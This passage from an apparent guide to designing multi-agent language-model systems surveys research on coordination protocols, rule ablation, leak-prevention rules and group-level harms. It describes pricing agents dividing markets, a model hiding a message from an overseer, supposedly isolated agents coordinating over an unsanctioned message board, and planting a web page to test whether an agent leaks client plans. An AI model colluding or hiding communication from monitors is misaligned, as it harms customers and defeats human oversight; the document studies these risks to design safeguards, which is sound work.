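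Unforeseen cases are a bigger problem. Suppose a client asks about a four-month-old company that has never published an annual report. The workflow stops at the second step, or it continues with an empty record and produces a report without figures. A free agent would probably look for the founders' previous companies instead. The learned programs of Kumar and colleagues handle such cases sensibly. When a program can't handle a case, it can return no result, and the system passes the case to a language model. This works only if the program detects that it can't handle the case, since returning a wrong answer doesn't trigger the fallback.

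Fixed procedures also need upkeep. In trial runs of a customer service procedure, Schabert and Peters found that two steps checked whether to escalate a complaint before checking whether it was already resolved. Agents followed the steps as written and got cases wrong, and the step-by-step version scored 14 points lower than the prompt. Using the records of each step, another agent found the fault and reordered the checks within a minute, which reduced the gap to 4 points. The records make repairs easier, but under a strict order every run repeats the mistake until somebody notices it.

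Qi and colleagues propose to automate some of this work. When a function in the program fails its tests, a model writes a replacement, and the system adopts the replacement only if it passes them all. This would help when the company register changes the format of its pages, but not when the law changes and the old tests still pass.

A better model can also make a fixed step unnecessary. Step-by-step delivery improved the small Ministral's results but slightly reduced the number of correct answers from the three larger models. A firm that replaces its model should rerun the comparison, because a rule that helped the old model may make the new one perform worse.

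The company-report team doesn't need a fixed order for most of its work. It has to get the registration number before it searches, run the checks before it drafts, and get a person's approval before it files. The kernel can enforce these three constraints using its log. The five searches between the first step and the checks can run in any of 120 orders, and there's no reason to prefer one.

The measurement should then also ignore differences among those 120 orders. If the designer counts each order as a separate path, ten harmless runs could have the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits. It makes more sense to record whether each run met the three constraints, whether it did all the required searches, what it cost and whether the report was right. Suppose the designer repeats 40 reports five times each, with and without the constraints. If adherence rises from 80% to 99% and accuracy stays the same,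 the constraints are worth keeping for the audit. If accuracy falls, the designer should look first at the reports on unusual companies.

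## Finding out which useful strategies the rules suppress

A kernel's log records which actions it refused, but not what the agents would have done without the rule. For example, if a fixed workflow had kept the idle analyst waiting for its turn, nobody would have found the Tarnbrook lawsuit, and the log would contain no refusal related to it. To find losses like this, the designer has to run the team without the rule and compare the results.

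### Fixed order, free roles

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) made such comparisons in more than 20,000 runs, with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The table shows the four main protocols. The pilot used eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, and the larger test used sixteen on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Protocol | Steps | Pilot score | Larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent reads the task and assigns roles and phases. The others then work in parallel. | 0.640 | 0.767 |
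| Sequential | Agents take turns in a fixed order. Each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks its own role or sits out. | 0.724 | 0.875 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce the role they intend to take. They read each other's announcements and then make a final choice. | 0.510 | Not reported |
| Shared | Agents can look up who did what in earlier tasks. All choose a role at the same moment, without seeing the others' choices. | 0.503 | Not reported |

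A separate language model marked each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the sum of the four marks divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1. The larger test used only tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The fixed order beat the coordinator on these tasks by 1.7 of the 16 points with Claude, and by similar margins with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

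Dochkina's explanation is that agents choose better when they can see finished work. An announced intention may change, a record of earlier tasks may not apply to the current one, and a coordinator's plan depends on one agent's judgement. Under the Shared protocol, several agents took the same role because none could see what the others were choosing.

Agents that chose their own roles rarely settled into one. Teams of eight used 5,006 different role names over the experiment, and sixteen Claude agents came up with 115 in ten tasks. But agents with different role names may still do similar work. For example, a "risk analyst" and a "compliance risk reviewer" may write much the same paragraph.

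Some agents also sat out when they judged that they had nothing to add. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that didn't contribute had chosen to withdraw, whereas under the coordinator all 60 had been told to stay out. In teams of 256, about 45% of agents were idle. Dochkina treats abstention as a sign of a capable model, because Claude abstained 8.6% of the time and GLM-5 only 0.8%. But Dochkina also writes that weaker models abstain too much, so it's unclear what a given abstention rate indicates about a model.

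### What Dochkina's comparison leaves out

The best protocol in the paper fixes the order of the agents, and the one that gives them the most freedom did worst. The paper is therefore not an argument for removing all central rules, despite its title.

The experiment also doesn't show that free roles caused the gain. In the Sequential protocol, unlike the Coordinator, agents choose their own roles and can also read finished work before they start. Dochkina's paper doesn't report the version needed to separate these two differences, in which agents take turns and read each other's work but have assigned roles.

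The closest test is a smaller one with eight agents, which compared free with fixed roles under a different protocol. Free roles raised Claude's score from 0.574 to 0.594 (+3.5%) and lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519 (−9.6%). Dochkina concludes that self-organisation works only above a certain level of capability. Yet GLM-5 scored 12.2% higher under the fixed order, where it also chose its own roles, than under the coordinator. GLM-5 may pick roles badly when it has little information but well enough when it can read what the other agents have done. If so, the threshold depends on what the agents can see as well as on the model.

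Dochkina writes that the choice of protocol explains 44% of the variation in quality, against about 14% for the choice of model. The 44% is the relative gap between the best and worst protocols in the pilot:

0.724 / 0.503 = 1.44

This percentage doesn't measure how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between protocols. It also depends on where the scale starts. No solution can score below 0.25, so it would be equally valid to measure from there, which would make the gap 87%. The 14% compares only two strong models, and in another part of the experiment the best of four models scored 174% higher than the worst. These figures don't establish whether the protocol or the model matters more.

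All the tasks were synthetic, and no person checked the scores. Dochkina acknowledges that a language-model judge may prefer longer answers, which could favour a protocol where each agent adds to what the others have written.

Free teams have also done badly elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports that self-organising teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short even when they were told which member was the expert. They looked for a compromise instead of deferring to the expert, and larger teams did this more. Seeking compromise also made the teams harder for a hostile member to mislead.

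Dochkina's results are a good reason to test whether the agents on the company-report team need assigned roles, but they don't justify dropping the constraints on order or allowing any agent to file.

### Testing whether a group is more than its parts

Counting role names can't show whether agents complement each other. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops a stricter test, which checks whether the whole group's behaviour contains information that no single member's behaviour does.

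Ten agents play a guessing game in which each names a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate, don't know how many others are playing, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all follow the same strategy usually get stuck. If the target is 137 and everyone guesses 14, the total is 140. If everyone then goes down to 13, the total is 130. The group can succeed only if its members act differently from one another, for example if seven stay at 14 and three move to 13.

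Riedl's main measure is

S = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(X(k) now; V next)

V is the group's error, the sum of the guesses minus the target. X(k) is how much agent k's guess differs from an equal share of the target, and the sum runs over all agents. I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. If S is positive, the group's current error reveals more about its next error than the agents' guesses do when the information from each guess is measured separately and added up.

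Suppose two agents each guess high or low in a way that looks random, but they alternate between agreeing and disagreeing. Let V be whether they agree. The current V predicts the next V perfectly, which is 1 bit of information, while either agent's guess alone provides none, so S = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Now suppose both agents always make the same guess and switch together every round, and let V be that guess. Each agent's guess alone predicts the next V perfectly, so S = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Such duplication can lower S enough to hide real teamwork, so Riedl adds other measures for pairs and groups of three.

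A positive value could still be due to chance, or to all agents reacting to the same feedback. Riedl therefore recalculates the measures on shuffled records. One shuffle swaps guesses among agents within each round, which keeps the total but removes any consistent roles. Another shifts guesses in time, which keeps each agent's pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. If the real record scores higher than the shuffled ones, the pattern depends on who guessed what, or when.

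Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules and a basic strategy. The second added a persona for each agent, with a name, job and personality. The third added a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

S was above zero on average with all three prompts, but this result depends on pooling hundreds of groups. Only about 3.5% of single groups were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. Personas made the agents differ more consistently from each other, though it made no detectable difference which personas they had. The guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error only with the instruction to consider others, and nearly all of that information was already in the guesses of the best pair.

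More coordination did not clearly lead to more success. With GPT-4.1, success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Personas raised the success rate for each of four other models, for example from 60% to 75% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 51% to 71% with Qwen3. Adding the instruction to consider others then lowered it for three of the four. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles about each other's guesses, until Riedl added a rule that an agent in doubt should repeat its last guess.

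Riedl doesn't claim that groups do better than one agent, and in this game they hardly could. One agent that named the total itself would find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. The agents need to coordinate only because ten of them share the task.

A designer can use the shuffles without the rest of the method. Suppose three agents search for the company-report team, and over many runs the analyst finds 14 of the 20 lawsuits. The designer randomly swaps the three agents' names for each lawsuit, counts again, and repeats this a few thousand times. The analyst would get 14 or more in about one shuffle in a thousand, so it has probably become the team's lawsuit finder, whether or not anyone gave it that role. The shuffles don't show why, and the analyst may just have run more searches than the others.

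### Extra computation as an explanation

Teams usually use more computation than a single agent, so they may do better only because they make more attempts. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent, which answered each question five times and took the majority answer, with six systems that design a team automatically. The single agent generally did as well or better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was difficult mathematics with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

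In one system, GPT-5 agents agreed immediately in over 90% of cases. Giving every agent the generic role of assistant worked slightly better than giving them expert roles (54.4% against 53.4%). Another system designed 14 workflows, and half of them just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers, which is nearly what the single agent was already doing.

All six systems were centrally run, so the study doesn't test freely organising teams. One of its results also strongly favours structure. On a test with long tables of share prices, GPT-5 got 57.0% right with repeated answers and 96.5%, at about the same cost, with a human-designed workflow in which code sent each investor's transactions to separate agents and compared the results.

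Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a similar objection in principle. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. Since the messages are made from C, they can't contain more information about the answer than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An ideal single agent with the full context should do at least as well as a team that works from messages. Tran and Kiela tested one agent and five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, giving each the same cap on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000, the gap was 0.3 points. The teams did better than the single agent with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning, and when Tran and Kiela corrupted most of the single agent's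 text.

The objection also applies to Dochkina's results. DeepSeek used about 47,000 tokens per task in the fixed order. It used only about 28,000 under the coordinator, judging by its score of 0.738 and the reported 0.026 points per thousand tokens. The fixed order may be better even with equal token use, but the experiment doesn't show this.

There are two good replies. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) point out that real agents make more mistakes as their context fills up, so the ideal agent in Tran and Kiela's argument doesn't exist. Dividing a job helps when fresh contexts prevent more errors than incomplete handoffs cause. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with invented values for an agent reconciling a ledger. Its chance of failing at a step rises from about 1% at the start to 5% by the 22nd transaction, and each handoff has about a 2% chance of causing a failure.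 One agent then completes a ledger of 20 transactions 57% of the time, while four agents with five transactions each complete it 71% of the time. They also measured both kinds of error on a real ledger task and correctly predicted that the divided version would win at 20, 50 and 100 steps. They tested only one task with one model.

The other reply is that agents sometimes reach answers together that none of them finds alone. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of three different models that worked out discussion strategies on 15 practice problems, then used them unchanged on new ones. The team averaged 66.7% on five mathematics and physics benchmarks, while its strongest member alone reached 58.7% with about the same amount of computation. Choosing the right answer whenever any member had found it alone would have scored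 59.0%. On one problem, all three models first answered incorrectly. One then supplied the main idea but made a counting error, the second corrected the count, and the third checked the result.

This is the strongest evidence here that a team can gain from more than extra computation. The lead over the selector is less convincing than the lead over the single model, because the team makes up to ten attempts with different strategies. The comparison also leaves out the computation spent on learning the strategies. And the team still follows rules, since the frozen strategies, which a model wrote in response to the team's failures, set the phases, the roles and who speaks when.

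On questions of knowledge and logic, a second team scored 72.8%, below the perfect selector's 79.6%. At least one of the team's attempts was right 87.9% of the time, so it often failed to recognise the right answer. Across eight benchmarks, the team's gain was larger where correct reasoning is easier to tell from incorrect. For a company report, this suggests that open discussion would help more in checking whether the regional revenues add up than in judging whether the chief executive is trustworthy.

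### Removing one rule at a time

A designer who lifts a rule and sees better reports therefore has to make sure that the improvement didn't come only from the team using more resources. The following procedure does this.

1. For each rule, write down which failure it should prevent and what that failure would cost.
2. Collect tasks with known answers, and replace the register, the client's mailbox and other outside systems with copies, so that a failure does no harm.
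3. Give every version the same model and the same spending limit, and record what it actually spends. Include a single agent with that limit.
4. Remove one rule and leave the others in place.
5. Run each task several times with the rule and several times without it.
6. Compare the quality of the reports, their cost and the worst outcomes.
7. Read the runs in which the rule blocked something, and let the blocked action go ahead in the copy to see what would have happened.

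A developer at Anthropic learned the reason for the fourth step by trial and error. The system had one agent that planned an application, one that wrote it and one that tested it. When the developer simplified the system radically, the results got worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time gave clearer answers. Without the planner, the applications had fewer features. Dividing the work into short stages was unnecessary with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The tester was still useful for work at the limit of what the model could do, but a waste of money for easier work. The developer judged the results without equal budgets or a fixed set of tasks, so this supports the procedure more than the particular findings.

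Testing the removal of one rule at a time can mislead the designer when two rules catch the same errors. If a source check and a person's approval both catch wrong figures, the reports may stay just as accurate when only one of them is removed, and the designer might conclude that neither is needed. Before deleting two rules that both seem useless, the designer should test the team with both removed.

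The rule has to be removed from the prompts as well as the kernel. Agents that have read "the analyst does not search" will mostly not try to search, so lifting only the kernel's block would change very little. For the same reason, a rule can suppress useful strategies even when the log contains few refusals.

### A rule that lowers quality and prevents a leak

Suppose the analyst can read the client's confidential notes, which say that the client wants to buy Tarnbrook. A search for "Tarnbrook takeover price" would reveal the plan to whoever runs the website. The designer therefore considers a kernel rule that no agent may search the web after opening the notes. In practice, this rule would stop the analyst from searching the web, and the team found the lawsuit through a web search.

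The designer runs the system on each of 40 companies, ten times with the rule and ten times without it, under the same spending limit. Repairing a rejected report costs $60 of a person's time, and the designer estimates that a leak would cost $20,000. The third row of the table shows a compromise that the designer tests later.

| Version | Reports accepted | Running cost per report | Leaks in 400 runs | Average total cost per report |
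|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst may search | 288 (72%) | $3.70 | 2 | $120.50 |
| Analyst may not search | 248 (62%) | $3.50 | 0 | $26.30 |
| Analyst may request searches | 280 (70%) | $3.75 | 0 | $21.75 |

The last column is the sum of the running cost, the repairs and the leaks. For the first row, this is 3.70 + 0.28 × 60 + 0.005 × 20,000 = 120.50.

The rule saves $94.20 per report when the cost of leaks is included. It would look like a mistake if judged only by report quality, because it makes one in ten otherwise acceptable reports need repair. If there were no leaks, the rule would add $5.80 to the cost of each report.

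That saving is estimated from only two leaks, so it is very uncertain. Two leaks in 400 reports is compatible with a true rate from about 0.06% to 1.8%. But even at 0.06%, leaks would cost $12 per report, about twice as much as the rule does. The rule pays for itself if the analyst leaks more than once in about 3,400 reports.

Suppose the designer had seen no leaks in the 400 runs without the rule. That would be almost no evidence about whether the rule is needed, because if leaks happened just often enough to justify the rule, 400 runs would show one only 11% of the time. At that rate, the designer would need over 10,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a leak. A few hundred runs are enough to measure a large difference in average quality, but too few to rule out a rare disaster.

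It is easier to make the failure more likely on purpose. The designer can write notes full of tempting search terms, or plant a web page with instructions to look up the client's name. This shows whether leaks can happen and whether the rule stops them, though not how often they happen in normal work. The designer also doesn't have to rely on the zero in the second row, which alone would be compatible with a leak rate of up to 0.75%. If the kernel works and every search passes through it, it refuses the analyst's searches however rarely the analyst tries.

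The designer then reads the blocked runs. In the 400 runs with the rule, some analysts tried to search anyway because they thought something was missing, and the kernel refused 90 searches. When the designer lets these searches run in the copy, 52 find only what the collector already has, 35 find something new, including 11 lawsuits, and 3 reveal the client's plan. In most of the useful searches, the analyst sees the name of a subsidiary in the annual report and looks it up in the court records.

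This suggests a narrower rule. The analyst is still not allowed to search, but it can send the collector a request with two fields, a registration number from the annual report and a type of record from a fixed list. The kernel rejects anything else, so the analyst can't put a sentence from the notes into the request. It could still reveal something through its choice of companies, though much less than with a free query. With this rule, reviewers accept 70% of the reports. The difference from 72% could easily be chance, so the team seems to have recovered most of what it had lost.

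One loss of $20,000 adds as much to the average total cost as 2,000 losses of $10. But a small firm that couldn't survive losing a client over a leak should keep the rule even if leaks are rarer than one in 3,400 reports.

As with a fixed order of steps, the designer should repeat the test after changing the model, starting with the rules that make up for a weakness in the old one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one such rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish its work too early when its context window was nearly full, so the developers regularly restarted it with an empty one. They found they could drop the restarts with Opus 4.5.

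## Preventing harmful coordination between agents

Agents that independently find useful ways to work together can also find harmful ones. Rules on single actions often fail to prevent the harm, because individually allowed messages, searches or prices may form a pattern that isn't allowed.

Suppose the firm now runs twenty copies of the company-report team, each with a limit of 60 searches. One morning all twenty have to look up cases at the same small court. Together they send 1,200 requests and the court's website stops working, although every team stayed within its limit. A kernel shared by all the teams could have prevented this by counting their combined requests to each website, because it could have identified and stopped the first request that would exceed the website's limit.

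Some group harms have no such step. Suppose the firm and its only competitor both let agents set prices, and over a month both agents raise the price of a report from $400 to $500. Each increase is legal. The agents may have learned that undercutting starts a price war, or both firms may be passing on higher costs. The prices would be the same either way, and the firm's kernel can't see the competitor's accounts.

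### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | When it occurs | Example from the twenty teams |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together | One team writes 5 April as 04/05, and another reads it as 4 May |
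| Conflict | Agents have different goals and end up worse off than necessary | Each team wants its own report quickly, and together they bring down the court's website |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they ought to compete or check each other | Two agents approve each other's claims unread so that both finish sooner |

Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination using two versions of GPT-3.5 as drivers. They trained one to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the US, and the other to pull over to the left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either convention would have worked if both drivers had followed it. This kind of failure is the easiest to prevent centrally because the designer only has to pick one convention, such as a single date format, and have the kernel reject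 anything else.

Conflict can be defined broadly as any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. In one experiment, 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases.

German petrol stations began adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude, although a rise in margins doesn't show how they did it.

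Miscoordination will probably decline as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing a goal that clashes with everyone else's interests.

The same behaviour can be useful in one setting and harmful in another. Three agents in a team that each take one kind of source are dividing the work as the designer intended, but two competing firms that each take one product are dividing the market. A kernel therefore needs a rule about which agents may cooperate on what, and it can't infer that rule from the messages. Reading the messages may not reveal what the agents are telling each other, either. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 got a hidden message past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

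### Biases that appear only in groups

A group can also develop a harmful pattern even when no agent has a harmful goal. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each encounter, two agents drawn at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and had no information that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models, the groups agreed on one letter within about 15 rounds.

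Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, even with models that had shown no significant preference when tested alone. Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a simpler game with only the letters Q and M. A new Llama 3.1 agent chose M 50.8% of the time, consistent with chance. After a success it nearly always repeated its letter, and after a failure it nearly always switched. A preference for M appeared after two failures in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, but an agent that had played Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this pushed the groups towards M.

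Stubborn agents could overturn an established convention. The share of the group needed ranged from 2%, or about one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. An attacker who controls one agent might therefore be able to change how a whole group behaves without sending any forbidden messages.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same researchers, examines how the bias depends on group size in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen's QwQ-32B. Running thousands of models at once would have cost too much, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word for each of an agent's 1,365 possible memories. They then simulated agents that chose words with those probabilities, and confirmed that the results closely matched direct runs of the models.

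The agents chose between two words with social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Across eleven such pairs, groups of 24 sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents already had, sometimes developed one that single agents lacked, and sometimes settled on the word that single agents chose less often. The word a group settled on also depended on the model. For "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences, but groups of QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

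Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 in all runs. This is partly because random variation averages out in larger groups. If each agent independently has a 55% chance of leaning towards a word, a majority leans that way in 57% of groups of three and in 99.9% of groups of 1,001. Real agents also influence each other, which this calculation leaves out.

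Flint and colleagues define the critical size as the group size above which groups that reach agreement always settle on the same word. It ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". The favoured word could also change with group size. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

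A test should use as many agents as the finished system, because a small pilot can be misleading. A designer who tested ten GPT-4o agents would see "White" win 28% of the time and might conclude that the outcome is fairly open, but a thousand agents would never choose it.

The naming game differs greatly from real work, though, because it rewards agreement, has no right answer, runs all agents in a group on the same model, and lets any agent meet any other. Flint and colleagues also point out that "bias" here means a gap between individual and group preferences, not a conflict with human values. Agents that assess documents can rely on facts, so other agents may influence them less. But some labels in a company report are nearly as arbitrary as a letter in the naming game. If the twenty teams can read each other's reports, they might all drift towards calling doubtful companies "high risk".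 The designer can reduce this danger by defining the label in advance and hiding other teams' verdicts from a team until it has reached its own.

### Preventing an act or penalising it

Research on norms in multi-agent systems began long before language-model agents. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) adopts this literature's distinction between regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible, and enforcement, which relies on monitoring and penalties. A kernel that refuses an action before it takes effect uses regimentation.

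In an early proposal, *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) suggested that designers agree on "social laws" in advance so that programs by different people can work side by side. They applied the idea to mobile robots, which a law might require to keep to the right in corridors. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) argue for laws that restrict agents as little as possible while still letting them reach their goals, because this leaves the agents more room to adapt. By this standard, a shared limit on requests per minute would be better for the court's website than a timetable that gives each team one hour a day.

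A social law helps only if agents obey it. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledges that the assumption of obedience is doubtful when each agent has a different designer, since obeying some laws might then be irrational. A kernel can work with unwilling agents, but only if it controls everything they do, which is realistic inside one firm and much less so in a market.

| | Making the act impossible | Penalising it afterwards |
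|---|---|---|
| Recognising the act | A program must recognise it before it takes effect | Evidence can build up over many actions |
| Control over agents | Every route to the act must pass through the kernel | Somebody must know which agent acted and be able to impose a cost |
| The agents' goals | Irrelevant | Agents must act to avoid the penalty |
| Harm before the rule takes effect | None, if the rule is right | Whatever happens before detection |
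| Example | Filing without approval | Raising prices in step with a competitor |

Closing every communication route between agents can be difficult, even when they run in separate environments. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, writing for the AI evaluator METR, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated over an unsanctioned message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

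Penalties may not deter a language model, because it has no money to lose and a fine is only a number in its prompt. The fine can change the model's behaviour if the prompt also tells it to maximise profit, but an agent whose only instruction is to finish a report may ignore it. Penalties also require agents to have lasting identities, since a penalised agent could otherwise return under a new name.

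For these reasons, the firm has little use for fines within its own teams. If a checker approves claims without reading them, the designer can replace it or require a second check. Penalties are more useful to the operator of the public register, which receives filings from many firms' agents. The operator can't inspect those agents, but it can fine a firm for false entries and suspend its access after repeated ones. It would still need to check entries in advance if they could ruin a company before anyone corrects them.

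### Three kinds of rule in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared having no rule, a written prohibition and enforced penalties in a simulated Cournot market, where firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two language models each ran a firm that could make two products, and they couldn't message each other.

The study replicates an earlier experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. In that experiment, each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, with the cheaper product different for each firm. The price of each product was

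price = 100 − (total output / 2)

If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. The price is about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 per round. If they divide the market so that each makes only its cheaper product, each sells 60 units at $70 and earns $1,800. Each firm gains about $356 per round at its customers' expense, and every quantity the firms choose is legal.

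The study measures this division of the market in two ways. Specialisation is how unevenly a firm divides its output between products. For a firm that makes *a* units of one product and *b* of the other, it works out as

CV = |a − b| / (a + b)

Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product:

HHI = s(1)² + s(2)²

With the figures above, competition gives a CV of 0.27 and an HHI of 0.54, and a fully divided market gives 1 for both. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculate how far each result exceeds the competitive level and convert the excess into a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A run reaches tier 4 if, for example, specialisation is more than 150% above the competitive level or concentration is more than 80% above it. A fully divided market exceeds both limits, with specialisation 267% and concentration 86% above the competitive level.

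The written prohibition was a notice in each firm's prompt that banned collusion, market division and restricting output. It warned that somebody might be watching but set no penalties. Under enforced penalties, an ordinary program monitored output and moved firms through a fixed series of states, from active to warned, fined and suspended. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and a suspended firm could produce nothing. Firms that stopped dividing the market could regain good standing.

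A public file called a governance graph listed the states and the permitted moves between them, and the program could make only those moves. The program logged every penalty. Each round, both firms received a notice with their status and advice on how to improve it.

The table shows the results of 90 runs with each kind of rule. Each firm used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the two firms in a run used either the same model or different ones.

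| Measure | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Excess specialisation, more specialised firm | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |

Penalties lowered the average tier for all six combinations of models. The written prohibition's overall effect was small enough to be due to chance. With GPT-5 Mini on both sides, the average tier rose from 2.93 to 3.60 under the prohibition, but with only 15 runs of each kind, that increase could also be due to chance. The prohibition also included an instruction for each firm to maximise its own profit, so the result shows a ban failing against a competing instruction. A ban might work better where agents have no such incentive to break it.

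In the runs without a rule, newer models also divided markets, though less consistently than in the earlier experiment, where the firms did so in all ten runs with different costs.

The paper gives a condition under which penalties should deter collusion:

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion. With the figures above, the lowest fine costs a colluding firm 35% of $1,800, or $630, and collusion earns it an extra $356. The fine therefore deters a firm that expects to pay it in at least 57% of the rounds in which it colludes. At the highest rate, 20% is enough. The paper defines p for a whole monitoring period but Δπ for one round. If a firm can collude for five rounds before the program reacts, the penalty has to outweigh five rounds of extra profit.

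### How far the market results can be trusted

The study measured success using tiers based on specialisation and concentration, which are nearly the same things the program penalised. Firms could lower their tier without lowering their prices. For example, if each made 30 units of both products, the price would be $70, as in a divided market, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than by competing, but the run would be in tier 0. The program might have caught this because it also looked for firms whose outputs stayed unusually similar, but the tiers would not have shown it.

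Total profit was 16% lower under enforced penalties than with no rule. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues attribute the fall to both weaker collusion and the fines, so it doesn't establish whether customers paid less.

The comparison also can't show how much of the effect came from the fines. Firms subject to fines also received notices every round to "diversify across commodities", while firms under the written prohibition received none. A fourth group with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices.

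The penalties mostly corrected collusion after it had started. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and the first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average. That delay may be tolerable when it means a few rounds of high prices, but it would be harder to accept if it let a few false entries into a register.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, and that the method still needs to be tested with more than two firms and with firms that can talk to each other. Their results are good evidence that language models respond to penalties that affect their stated goal, but weaker evidence that these penalties protect customers.

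### Faults at the centre

Monitoring a whole group of agents requires a central component, and a fault in that component affects every agent. Suppose a firm can either give each of its twenty teams its own version of a rule or have them all share one, and any version has a 2% chance of containing a serious mistake.

| | Separate versions | One shared version |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of teams affected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
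| Chance that at least one team is affected | 33% | 2% |
| Chance that all twenty are affected | Practically zero | 2% |

The shared version fails less often, but when it does, every team fails at once. That is worse if the firm could survive one bad report but not twenty. A correct central rule can also become outdated for every team on the same day. If company filings switch from thousands of dollars to dollars, a shared rule that multiplies every figure by 1,000 will make all twenty teams overstate revenue, and a check that uses the same rule will miss the error.

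Separate versions don't help if they contain the same mistakes, and Hammond and colleagues list uniform agents as a risk in themselves. Twenty freely organised teams using the same model may all misread the same table, even if no central rule causes the error.

A hostile takeover is worse than a mistake because an attacker who controls the kernel can approve any filing and block any correction. If an attacker controls only an orchestrator, they can send instructions to every agent below it, but a separate kernel would still block forbidden actions. The orchestrator should therefore not be able to change the kernel's rules.

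The best available evidence on group structure covers faulty workers but not a faulty centre. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six existing multi-agent systems. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made hard-to-notice errors, or inserted errors into its messages. The systems worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

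| Structure | How it works | Drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher agent receives the work of several others | 5.5% |
| Flat | Agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

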